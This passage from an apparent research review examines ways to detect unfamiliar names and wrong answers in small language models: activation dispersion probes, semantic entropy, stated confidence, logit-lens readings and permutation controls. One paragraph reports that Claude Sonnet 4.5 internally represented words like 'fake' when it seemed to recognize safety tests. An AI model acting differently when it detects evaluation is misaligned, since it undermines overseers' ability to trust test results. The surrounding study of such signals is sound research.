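| 1.5 billion | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.831 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.718 | 0.759 | 0.833 |
| 7 billion | 0.681 | 0.711 | 0.926 |
| 11 billion | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.932 |

Semantic entropy is hardly better than first-token entropy at telling famous athletes from invented ones, even though it requires five generated answers and a second model. Both score well below dispersion, which scores 0.946 to 0.984 on the same names. Brzezinka considers his semantic entropy results a lower limit because researchers typically sample ten or more answers.

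In every model, answers about invented athletes were more consistent than answers about obscure real ones. In the 11-billion-parameter model, average semantic entropy was 0.26 for famous athletes, 0.97 for invented ones and 1.29 for obscure ones. Semantic entropy would therefore make invented athletes look better known than obscure real ones. The models may give a standard biography when a name sounds Polish but offers no other clue, though nobody has tested this.

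The smallest model's answers varied considerably even for famous athletes, who probably appeared often in its training data. Their average semantic entropy was 0.91. Some of that variation may be harmless, because "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" has several good one-sentence answers with different meanings.

Semantic entropy seems to be better at finding wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.776, 0.829 and 0.872 in the three larger models. Brzezinka contrasts this with dispersion, which predicts errors about famous athletes poorly, but the two tests used different groups of athletes. The semantic entropy test included all 126 athletes, and the strict judge had passed only 2, 10 and 19 of them in the three models.

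Most of the "wrong" group are therefore obscure and invented athletes. If all 84 of them counted as wrong, a detector that perfectly separated famous athletes from the rest, using no information about errors, would score 0.89 in the 11-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.872 for semantic entropy. By the same calculation, it would also outscore semantic entropy in the other two models. These results do not establish that semantic entropy detects errors rather than unfamiliarity.

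Brzezinka's twelve-model study has a fairer test of errors because it includes only real entities. Its test of familiarity uses the same 240 real and 80 invented names as the harder test of the probe. Brzezinka reports AUROCs for the same four large models:

| Model | First-token entropy, real vs. invented | Semantic entropy, real vs. invented | First-token entropy, wrong vs. right | Semantic entropy, wrong vs. right |
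|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.661 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM, 12 billion | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.629 | 0.782 |
| Gemma-4, 12 billion | 0.560 | 0.477 | 0.355 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.407 | 0.480 | 0.441 | 0.806 |

Semantic entropy does not distinguish real from invented names in Gemma-4 or Qwen3. For Qwen3, this is probably because the model knows hardly any of the real entities. At least three of its five sampled answers were correct for only 7 of the 240 real entities, so its answers about the others may vary as much as those about invented names. Refusals complicate the result for Gemma-4, which declined in 62 percent of its answers about invented entities and 44 percent of those about real ones. When all five answers are refusals, semantic entropy is zero because they mean the same thing.

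Semantic entropy detects wrong answers most consistently in the comparison, scoring 0.76 to 0.81, while Brzezinka's probe ranges from 0.41 to 0.91. The Gemma-4 results are hard to interpret because the judge marked about 88 percent of the model's refusals as correct. This favors semantic entropy, which gives refusals a low score, over a probe that marks the same entities as unfamiliar. The Qwen3 figure depends on those 7 entities and has a 95 percent interval of 0.64 to 0.95. Bielik's 0.805 is the most reliable figure, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.86, but its lead over the probe's 0.764 is not statistically significant.

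### Why samples and activations catch different errors

A familiarity probe at the prompt point measures how the model has processed the name, while semantic entropy measures how much its answers vary. The two measures can disagree in either direction. For example, a model might give water's freezing point on Xylon as 0 °C in all five samples because that is the figure for Earth. Semantic entropy would be zero, but a probe could still detect that "Xylon" is unfamiliar.

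Sampling works better than a probe when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. If a model credits Robert Lewandowski with a different false title each time, a probe will still classify his name as familiar, but the sampled answers will disagree. If the model gives the same false world championship every time, neither method will detect the error.

The difference is partly due to what researchers train the probes to find. Since the activations determine how much the answers vary, they must contain information about that variation before the first word. Training a probe to separate famous from invented names does little to make it use that information. Other researchers, whose work Brzezinka cites, have trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. Such a probe would remove the need to sample repeated answers, but like semantic entropy, it would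 miss errors that the model repeats.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user who sees only a model's text can ask it to rate its confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) did this with eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using science questions and questions about common misconceptions. Every model's median rating was between 80 and 100 percent on both sets of questions. This includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got only 22 percent of the misconception questions right, slightly fewer than guessing would.

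In models below 2 billion parameters, the confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as chance (AUROC 0.48 to 0.53). The largest Qwen model reached 0.63 to 0.66. Larger models' ratings were closer to their actual accuracy overall, but mainly because accuracy rose toward the ratings, which were similar at every model size.

Shen proves that any adjustment that keeps a model's confidence ratings in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the ratings get no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, suppose a model gives every answer a confidence rating of 90 percent, but only 30 percent of its answers are correct. Changing every 90 to 30 makes the average confidence match the accuracy but still doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

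Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the same pattern on 524 trivia questions. On average, seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters rated their confidence at 95 percent or higher for 91.7 percent of their answers. The few lower ratings contained some information, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68. Average ratings across the seven models also fell on harder questions (correlation 0.50), but a single rating from one model is rarely useful because it is nearly always close to 100. When asked for a verbal category such as "almost certain" instead, most of the models failed to answer the trivia question properly, and their accuracy fell below 5 percent.

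These studies used questions that have answers, but Pandey and colleagues also asked 110 questions with false premises, such as asking for a property of something that does not exist. For 69 percent of them, Apple's model made up an answer and gave it a rating of at least 80 percent. The rate was 26 percent for Gemma 3 4B, 13 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. Small models therefore differ widely in how often they accept a false premise, although Apple's model ran on different software, which may explain some of the gap.

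Stated confidence may be misleading about invented things. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families about real facts and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models rated their confidence highest for the inventions, and these ratings predicted accuracy worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. Entropy averaged over the answer's tokens did better, with an AUROC of 0.757 across all the models. But it failed for invented citations, which the models produced with more certainty than real ones.

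Token probabilities can also improve on a stated rating when the question is about confidence itself. Kapikiran and colleagues had each model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was correct, with A for yes and B for no. Instead of reading the reply, they computed

confidence = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

With this score, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.65 on the three sets of questions. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64, although it answered far more questions correctly. By contrast, Pandey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.50 for the confidence ratings that a Ministral model of the same size stated in words, but they used different questions, so the comparison is rough. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, also finds that entropy from a single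 pass separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does.

Kapikiran and colleagues tried nine scores. For Ministral, the best score on each of the three question sets reached 0.62, 0.72 and 0.74, but they selected it using the same data, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Adding "none of the above" to the model's own candidate answers and treating that option's probability as a sign of doubt also helped. None of these tests involved invented entities, so they show that a small model's probabilities contain some information about its errors, but not whether they reflect that a name is unfamiliar.

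*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason why a model's stated confidence reflects so little of this information. The researchers found one direction in the activations that tracks whether an answer is accurate and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, so a shift along the accuracy direction would barely change the activations' position along the confidence direction. When the researchers shifted activations along the confidence direction, the stated ratings changed accordingly.

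## Do one-billion-parameter models detect a fictional question and then suppress the doubt?

A small model can express high confidence even when its activations contain signs of an error, possibly because later layers suppress uncertainty that the middle layers represent. The strongest claim of this kind about the smallest models comes from an exploratory study posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026 by an author new to this kind of research. The author compared questions about real and fictional subjects in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and concluded that some attention heads detect uncertainty and others suppress it, which leaves a confident wrong answer.

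### Reading doubt from the middle layers

The study relies on the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector from an earlier layer:

lens probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here *h* is the residual stream after that layer, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and *W* is the matrix that gives each token its score. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

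The author applied the lens at the last token of the prompt and added up the probabilities of these words: "unknown", "unsure", "'t", "unable", "impossible", "doesn't", "exist", "fictional", "imaginary", "hypothetical", "made" and "up". The author calls this total the "uncertainty mass". If "unknown" had a probability of 0.4 percent, "fictional" 0.1 percent and the rest zero, the uncertainty mass would be 0.5 percent.

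The main pair of prompts asked for the freezing point of water, one "at standard atmospheric pressure" and the other "on Planet Xylon". In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, the total for Xylon spiked at layer 11 and then fell. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the total spiked several times, with the largest spike at layer 8.

The author then ablated single heads, setting their output to zero, and measured how the total changed. It rose without some heads in layer 14, so those heads seemed to suppress it. It also rose, by 0.000009 and 0.000016, when the author ablated either of two heads in layer 4 that had not stood out in the lens results. The author inferred that a few heads detect uncertainty and the rest suppress it.

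In a third experiment, the author copied one head's output from the real question into the run on the Xylon question. This lowered the total by about 14 percent for a head in layer 11 of Llama and by 7 percent for a head in layer 8 of Qwen. Copying in the other direction raised the total for the real question.

The Llama head attended more to the fictional words than to the corresponding words of the real question. The author says the head behaves like a detector of rare or out-of-distribution tokens. This is a much weaker claim than saying it detects uncertainty, because the name of a real but obscure planet could have the same effect. The author also acknowledges that a 14 percent change leaves most of the supposed circuit unidentified.

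### Can the logit lens be trusted at these layers?

The lens assumes that middle layers represent a word along the same direction as the last layer, which is often untrue. According to a summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the lens is biased toward some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is highly informative in the final third of a network but often produces gibberish in early layers. By that rule, the Llama spike, at the twelfth of 16 layers, is in the more reliable region, but the largest Qwen spike, at the ninth of 28, is in the first third.

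Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's vector, in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In early layers, the logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first and greatly underestimated common ones. Its readings moved closer to the model's real output in later layers. The logit lens could therefore give a word like "imaginary" spurious probability that later disappears, even if the model never represented it as a possible answer. Qwen's total was somewhat raised in early layers for the question about ordinary water, as one would expect if part of the signal is noise.

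Small models may be especially prone to this problem because many, including the small Llama-3.2 models (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026), save parameters by using the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. Even with the tuned lens, predictions from the input layer differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the shared version and 7.0 in the other. The gap narrows in later layers, so this matters less for a spike at layer 11.

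That spike could still change under a better lens, such as the tuned lens, which the forum author did not try. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model, whose ninth layer is at the same relative depth as the spike. At that layer, the logit lens ranked the right next token first 22.7 percent of the time and the tuned lens 29.7 percent, compared with 39.0 percent at the last layer. But switching to the tuned lens made little difference to the results in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used yes-or-no questions.

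In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ran the closest test of the lens in the same model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B 500 trivia questions, and for 423 of them the model did not rank the first token of the right answer highest. They counted this token as readable in the middle layers if it scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type. It was readable for 27.2 percent of these failures with the logit lens, 38.5 percent with the tuned lens and 28.1 percent with a trained probe. A probe trained on random labels flagged 13.9 percent.

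The lens can therefore recover some real information from a one-billion-parameter model. But the right answer was readable with all three methods in only 10.4 percent of the failures, well under half the share that the logit lens flagged. A positive reading on a single question depends heavily on the method, so a spike on a few prompts is weak evidence.

Ruscio and Thompson also corrected an earlier version of their work that had normalized the final vector twice. The distorted vector gave the model's real top token only 78 percent of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 16 percent in Qwen2.5-3B, and they withdrew one of their conclusions. Checking that the lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer would catch such errors, but the forum author doesn't report doing this.

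### What the word list measures

Several entries in the list have little to do with doubt. The fragment "'t" appears in "don't" and "isn't", and "made" and "up" are everyday words. Those two are a particular problem in a question about a planet, because descriptions of planets often say what they are "made up of". The total also doesn't show which words caused a spike. A rise in "fictional" would support the author's reading much better than a rise in "up".

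The prompts differ in topic as well as in whether their subject is fictional. One is about a laboratory measurement, and the other is about a planet whose name suggests science fiction. A model might raise the probability of "fictional" or "hypothetical" because these words are common in text about imaginary worlds, just as it might raise the probability of "alien". This association could help the model recognize that Xylon is invented, but the association alone is not a judgment that the answer is unknown.

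Asking for water's freezing point on a fictional planet is also a poor test of ignorance. Only extreme pressure changes the freezing point much, so 0 °C is a reasonable estimate for most planets where water can be liquid. A model that gives this figure for Xylon may be using learned facts about water rather than suppressing doubt about the planet.

The author measured the total where the answer begins, so it can be close to zero even when the model is about to express doubt. For example, the answer "The planet Xylon is fictional" starts with "The". Ruscio and Thompson avoided a similar problem by putting three worked examples before each question, because base models otherwise often began with a word other than the answer.

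### A falling probability without suppression

The argument for suppression starts from the drop in probability after the spike. But a token's probability can drop simply because another token's score rises. Suppose "unknown" and "The" are the only two candidates and both have a score of 3 in one layer, so each has a probability of 50 percent. If later layers raise the score of "The" to 8 and leave "unknown" at 3, the probability of "unknown" drops to 0.7 percent without any layer suppressing it.

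Words that describe what a model is processing also tend to disappear from lens readings in the last layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a layer's vector would affect the model's present and future words, averaged over a thousand prompts. One prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Anthropic model, for introspection. As the model counted to five, words about introspection ranked highly until the last few layers, where the readings switched to the predicted next token. This switch does not show that the last layers suppress introspection.

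The same research makes the first half of the forum author's idea more plausible. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet's middle layers when the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Removing these representations could change its behavior, so such words can reflect something the model uses. However, even the Jacobian lens gave noisy readings in roughly the first third of the network, and Sonnet is much more capable than Llama-3.2-1B.

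A word may also lose because it had too little support from the start. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and Thompson raised the final vector's support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the right first token rank highest in 83.0 percent of the failures. Adjusting the competing token to its typical level in successes had the same effect in only 4.3 percent. These edits rely on knowing the right answer and do not explain why its support was weak, but they show that weak support is a serious alternative to active suppression. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training rewards guessing, so it may give doubt little support.

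Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, compared how models process certain and uncertain answers. They applied the tuned lens to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, treating wrong answers as the uncertain ones. The probability of the chosen letter rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, although it ended lower for wrong ones. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later, but the correlation was below 0.3 in about 80 percent of model and question-set pairs.

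This is some evidence against a special late stage for uncertain answers, but only weak evidence against the forum author's hypothesis. Kim and colleagues calculated probabilities only over the answer letters, so a brief rise in "unknown" would not have appeared in their results.

### How much do the head experiments establish?

The reported effects of removing the layer-4 heads are tiny. The larger effect, 0.000016, would change the first word of about one sampled answer in 60,000. Both models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, and if every token were equally likely, twelve of them would have a combined probability of a little under 0.0001, which is more than four times the larger effect.

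Slight damage to the model could produce an effect of this size. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.990 and the listed words share 0.0001. If removing a head lowers the top token to 0.988 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the listed words' total rises by 0.00002 to 0.00012, and every other unlikely word rises by the same percentage. This would explain why removing even arbitrary heads in layer 4 raised the total, without assuming that most of the network suppresses doubt.

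Models also have parts that adjust confidence in general. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) describes "entropy neurons", which effectively scale down all the logits, making the prediction less concentrated. A head that influenced such neurons would change the probability of "unknown" along with thousands of unrelated words.

Setting a head to zero can also create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. A common alternative is to replace the head's output with its output on another suitable prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of method affects such results, and cautions that single estimates can mislead when researchers scan many components and pursue the promising ones. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads in each layer, so the largest effect in a layer will look impressive partly because it was selected from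 32.

The patching experiment replaces a head's output with its output from the real question instead of setting it to zero. But the two main prompts share only their first seven words, so the replacement may add information about atmospheric pressure as well as remove information about Xylon. The effect works in both directions, which shows that the head's output affects the total but not that it carries doubt. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the starting total. If that total were 0.0001, a 14 percent reduction would be 0.000014, about the same as the effect of removing an arbitrary head.

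Ruscio and Thompson ran a patching experiment with a more informative control. They found 28 cases in which Llama-3.2-1B answered a question correctly with one prompt format but not with another. Copying the late-layer residual stream from the successful format into the failed one restored the correct first token in 75 percent of these cases. Copying it from a different question never did, so the effect depended on the particular fact.

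Results from slightly larger models also make a small set of specialized heads less likely. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) used a probe to select attention heads that helped predict wrong answers in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. About half of Llama's selected heads were in the middle third of the network, and the rest were spread over the early and late layers. Removing selected heads one at a time had a limited effect on performance, but removing whole groups of middle layers reduced it.

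### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the question the same and change only the planet. "How long is a year on ___?" would work better than a question about the freezing point because the answer can't be worked out from the properties of water. To separate the effect of a name being fictional from the effect of it being rare, the experiment could include famous fictional planets, such as Tatooine from *Star Wars*, and real planets with little-known names, such as Dimidium, the official name of a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi.

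| Planet | Kind | Signal if heads detect fiction | Signal if heads detect rare names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | famous, real | low | low |
| Tatooine | famous, fictional | high | low |
| Dimidium | obscure, real | low | high |
| Xylon | invented | high | high |

The forum study compared only real and fictional subjects, for which both explanations predict the same result. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by testing dozens of names of each kind, matched for length and number of tokens. They could also use half of the names to choose the heads and the other half to test them.

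The word list needs controls too. One list could contain equally common words unrelated to doubt, and another could contain words about space and science fiction, such as "galaxy" and "alien". At each layer, researchers would calculate

contrast = log (total probability of doubt words ÷ total probability of control words)

Softmax divides both totals by the same number, so the contrast between them stays the same if the model merely becomes more certain of some other word. If the model suppresses doubt, the contrast should fall in late layers, and fall further for Xylon than for Mars. A tuned lens should show the same pattern.

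Changes in the model's answers would be the deciding evidence. If certain attention heads suppress doubt, replacing their outputs with those from comparable prompts should make the model answer more often that it has no record of Xylon, while still giving the correct length of a Martian year. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same layers should not have this effect.

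## Could the measurements be picking up unusual names, question wording or chance?

The planet experiment needs matched names and control words because something other than doubt about the planet could produce a high score. The near-perfect AUROCs for separating famous from invented names in the Bielik models could likewise come from the odd look of invented names, or from trying many layers and keeping the best. Probes that predict errors have a further weakness, because the question alone is often enough to predict which answers will be wrong. Each of these explanations would produce results that familiarity would not, so researchers can test them separately.

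### Picking the best of many layers

If the labels "famous" and "invented" were assigned at random, the AUROC would vary around an average of 0.5. With 42 names in each group, about one score in 20 would fall below 0.38 or above 0.62. In the smallest Bielik model, Brzezinka calculated two dispersion statistics in each of 32 layers and counted separation in either direction, whether the score was above or below 0.5. If those 64 scores were independent, at least one would fall outside the 0.38 to 0.62 range in 96 percent of experiments with random labels. The true percentage is lower because neighboring layers tend to give similar scores, but 0.5 is still clearly too low a benchmark for the best of 64 scores.

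Brzezinka found a better benchmark with a permutation test:

1. Keep the activations for all 84 athletes, but shuffle the labels so that they no longer mean anything.
2. Compute the AUROC for every layer and both statistics, and keep the best one, just as in the real analysis.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed.

This score, the permutation floor, was between 0.701 and 0.715 in the four models. For the probe, which he refitted on 1,000 shuffles, it was between 0.721 and 0.742. The shuffles averaged about 0.65. Step 2 is essential because a test that shuffled the labels but looked only at the winning layer would ignore the advantage gained by choosing that layer. Luck in choosing a layer cannot explain the real scores, which were all 0.946 or more, because none of the shuffles came close to them.

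A permutation test shows that there is some signal, but the best layer's score may still be inflated. Choosing the layer on half of the athletes and scoring it on the other half barely lowered the smallest model's scores, and the results were similar in the larger models. Across 200 random splits, dispersion averaged 0.928 to 0.970 in the four models and the probe averaged 0.977 to 0.993, at most 0.02 below the original figures. Entropy alone fell further in the 11-billion-parameter model, from 0.896 to 0.836.

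Neither check tests the effect of clipping extreme neuron values, because every shuffle and split used the same clipping setting. Clipping can change dispersion considerably. For example, four neurons with values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.84 nats. Clipping the 3 to a 2 raises the entropy to 1.15 nats, more than halfway to the 1.39 nats of four equal neurons.

Brzezinka tried four clipping settings in the smallest model, and entropy in the best layer stayed far above the floor at all of them. Layer 22 fell close to chance when he clipped at the 95th percentile, but scored 0.782 at the 99.9th and 0.731 with no clipping. He did not test other settings in the larger models.

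### Unusual names

Scoring above chance shows only that the two groups of names differ in some way, possibly only in length. Famous names tend to break into fewer tokens. Under the tokenizer that the two smaller Bielik models share, names average 3.19 tokens for famous athletes, 3.98 for obscure athletes and 3.90 for invented ones. Counting tokens therefore separates famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.681, without running the model.

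Comparing all three groups in pairs is more informative. The table gives the AUROC of the better dispersion statistic for athletes, followed by the AUROC of token count alone.

| Measure | Famous vs. invented | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Dispersion, 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Dispersion, 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
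| Dispersion, 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |
| Token count, two smaller models | 0.681 | 0.694 | 0.515 |
| Token count, two larger models | 0.612 | 0.518 | 0.638 |

Dispersion separates famous athletes from obscure ones well, but it does badly at separating obscure athletes from invented ones. If it measured only how strange a name looks, the results should be reversed, because the famous and obscure athletes all have real names. This is the study's best evidence that strange-looking names are not the main cause of the high scores.

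If dispersion measured only familiarity, and the models knew nothing about either obscure or invented athletes, the scores in the last column should be at chance, or about 0.5 for a single layer chosen in advance. But Brzezinka again reports the best layer, and the groups are the same size as in the permutation test, so luck alone could produce a score of about 0.70. The smallest model's 0.699 is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. The two largest models' scores are clearly above 0.70, as are the probe's, which range from 0.819 to 0.913 on this comparison across the four models.

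The models' activations therefore differ between obscure and invented people. This may be because the names differ in form, or because the models may store a few facts about some of the obscure athletes. The higher dispersion scores in the larger models don't show which explanation is right, because those models can store more facts but also use a different tokenizer, which splits invented names into more tokens than obscure ones.

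Brzezinka treats the scores in the last column as an upper limit on how much the form of the names contributes to the main result. The form could contribute more than that, because a property that sets famous names apart from both other groups can raise the main score without raising the scores in the last column. Length in tokens is one such property. In the two smaller models, it separates famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.681 but obscure from invented names with only 0.515.

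Name length itself is unlikely to explain the results. In the two larger models, token count barely separates famous from obscure athletes (0.518), while dispersion separates them almost perfectly. Brzezinka also matched the names of writers and musicians more closely by length. In those domains, token count scores between 0.500 and 0.509 on famous and invented names, while dispersion scores at least 0.946. Cities were harder to match because a few major Polish cities have single-token names, and no invented name can be that short.

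Names can also differ in their letter sequences. Brzezinka's twelve-model study includes classifiers that use character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "Mał", "ały", "łys" and "ysz" in "Małysz". The best of these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with at most 0.61 for length or token count. His probes on the largest model in each family scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher than that classifier.

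The figure of 0.786 is only what these classifiers learned from 1,440 names, though Brzezinka describes it as a ceiling on what the form of a name can explain. A language model is trained on vastly more names and could be much better at distinguishing the ones that sound natural. The probe's higher score makes it less likely that the form of the names alone explains the result, but doesn't rule it out. Brzezinka acknowledges that he did not match the names on letter sequences or on how common their parts are.

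Recombining the names of famous people could test this. "Robert Małysz" joins the first name of a famous footballer to the surname of a famous ski jumper, so both parts should be familiar even though the combination is not. If a probe still scored such names as unfamiliar, it would have to be using more than the first name and surname separately. Brzezinka suggests another test, using real entities that became known only after the model's training ended.

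### Question wording

Brzezinka asked the same question about every entity within each domain, so differences in wording cannot explain why his probes separate famous names from invented ones. The result may not hold for other wordings, though, because a probe may have learned to recognize familiarity only after one particular question.

This happened in Brzezinka's transfer tests with cities, the only domain where the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". In the three larger models, transfer scores involving cities averaged 0.08 to 0.13 lower than those between groups of people. When writers and cities shared the question "Co wiesz o…?" ("What do you know about…?"), probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities, but probes trained on cities still did worse on writers. The two lowest scores in the original tests came from probes trained on cities and tested on athletes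 and musicians. Brzezinka did not repeat those tests with the shared question, so it is unknown how much of their shortfall was due to wording.

The twelve-model study includes a larger change, from Polish to English. Brzezinka kept each name as it was but replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is". He trained a probe in one language and tested it in the other, using four Bielik models and two Gemma-4 models. He measured

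retention = AUROC in the other language ÷ AUROC in the training language

Retention was 96 to 101 percent on famous and invented names, but the probe had been trained on the same names in the first language, so it could have partly memorized them. On new names, retention stayed at 98 to 100 percent in the Bielik models but fell to between 74 and 93 percent in the Gemma-4 models.

Retention makes a weak result look better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a probe scores 0.85 in the language it was trained on. At 74 percent retention, it scores 0.63 in the other language, but guessing there would still give 59 percent retention. The probe's advantage over guessing has fallen from 0.35 to 0.13, a loss of almost two thirds.

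Gemma's familiarity signal is also weaker than Bielik's when the probe stays in one language. This is more likely because Gemma knows less about these Polish entities than because the questions were in Polish, since switching to English questions made the signal slightly weaker on average. These results don't establish that the signal is independent of language, because the names stayed Polish and there was only one question in each language.

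Probes that predict errors are sensitive to wording too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested such probes on medical questions written in several registers, or styles of language. In the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC varied by 0.095 between registers. A score based on the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true varied less, by 0.063.

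### Predicting errors from the question alone

Ordinary question sets are more vulnerable than Brzezinka's because their questions differ in much more than the name. A probe can therefore predict many errors just by recognizing the topic. Seo and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a method they call the Approximate Question-side Effect:

1. Have a model, in their case the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, answer a set of questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
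2. Train a classifier to predict these marks from LLaMA's activations just before the answer.
3. Train a second classifier of the same design to predict the same marks from the output of sBERT, a separate model with 22.7 million parameters that converts sentences into vectors.
4. Subtract the second classifier's score from the first's.

The second classifier receives no information about LLaMA's internal state, so its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect. Seo and colleagues attribute the rest of the first score to LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge:

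contribution of self-awareness ≈ score from LLaMA's activations − score from sBERT's vectors

The experiment used four question sets and harder versions of each. The harder versions either exclude question types that are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, or test the classifiers on topics absent from their training data. The table gives AUROCs, with differences calculated before rounding.

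| Question set | Version | Question only | LLaMA's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | easy types removed, new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA | easy types removed | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
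| Explain | original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Seo and colleagues also report a question-only score of 0.684 for the original HotpotQA, which would raise the difference to 0.122. The question-only scores for two other datasets, HaluEval and SimpleQuestions, are 0.684 and 0.681.

An AUROC of 0.8 on one of these sets is therefore much less impressive than it looks. On ParaRel, a classifier given only the question, with no access to LLaMA's internal state, reaches 0.826. LLaMA answers nearly all questions correctly on some ParaRel topics and nearly none on others, so the topic alone predicts most of the errors. On new topics, this classifier drops almost to chance, and the probe loses almost half its advantage over guessing.

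The subtraction assumes that information about the question and information about the model contribute separately and add up, but the two often overlap. Suppose LLaMA often gets history questions wrong and its activations reflect this. The second classifier can learn the same pattern from the topic, so the subtraction removes it even if the activations contain real information about gaps in LLaMA's knowledge. sBERT may also encode some information about which names are famous, since it was trained on text too. The method would then count part of LLaMA's familiarity with famous names as a property of the question.

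AUROC also has a maximum of 1.0, so a high question-only score leaves less room for improvement. Seo and colleagues suggest that classifiers use more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, because the improvement over the question-only score usually grows. But as a share of the gap between the question-only score and 1.0, the improvement from activations hardly changes on ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA. It is between 29 and 40 percent in both the original and harder versions. On Explain, which asks for open-ended descriptions, it drops from 50 to 17 percent.

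A much simpler signal did better than the probe on several of the harder versions. Seo and colleagues prompted LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token. This scored 0.731 against the probe's 0.703 on new ParaRel topics, and 0.755 against 0.728 on the harder Mintaka. Ordinary answers often begin by repeating the subject of the question, which makes the first token easy to predict whether or not the model can answer correctly. The one-word instruction avoids this.

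Kazei made a similar comparison in smaller models, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. He trained four classifiers that did not use the activations. One used the words of the question, another used features such as length and year, and the other two added the topic and the expected difficulty. He then subtracted the best classifier's accuracy from the probe's.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. On obscure facts from before the training cutoff, it was 2.5 points worse. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test groups. Kazei notes that the comparison also slightly favors the probe, because he picked the best of 29 layers for it but the best of only four other classifiers.

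The activations helped more in predicting whether a model would decline a question or answer it wrongly. The gain was 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. But on two other question sets, Llama's activations improved predictions of correct answers by 21 to 25 points. Small models therefore differ widely in how much their activations improve on predictions made from the question alone, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

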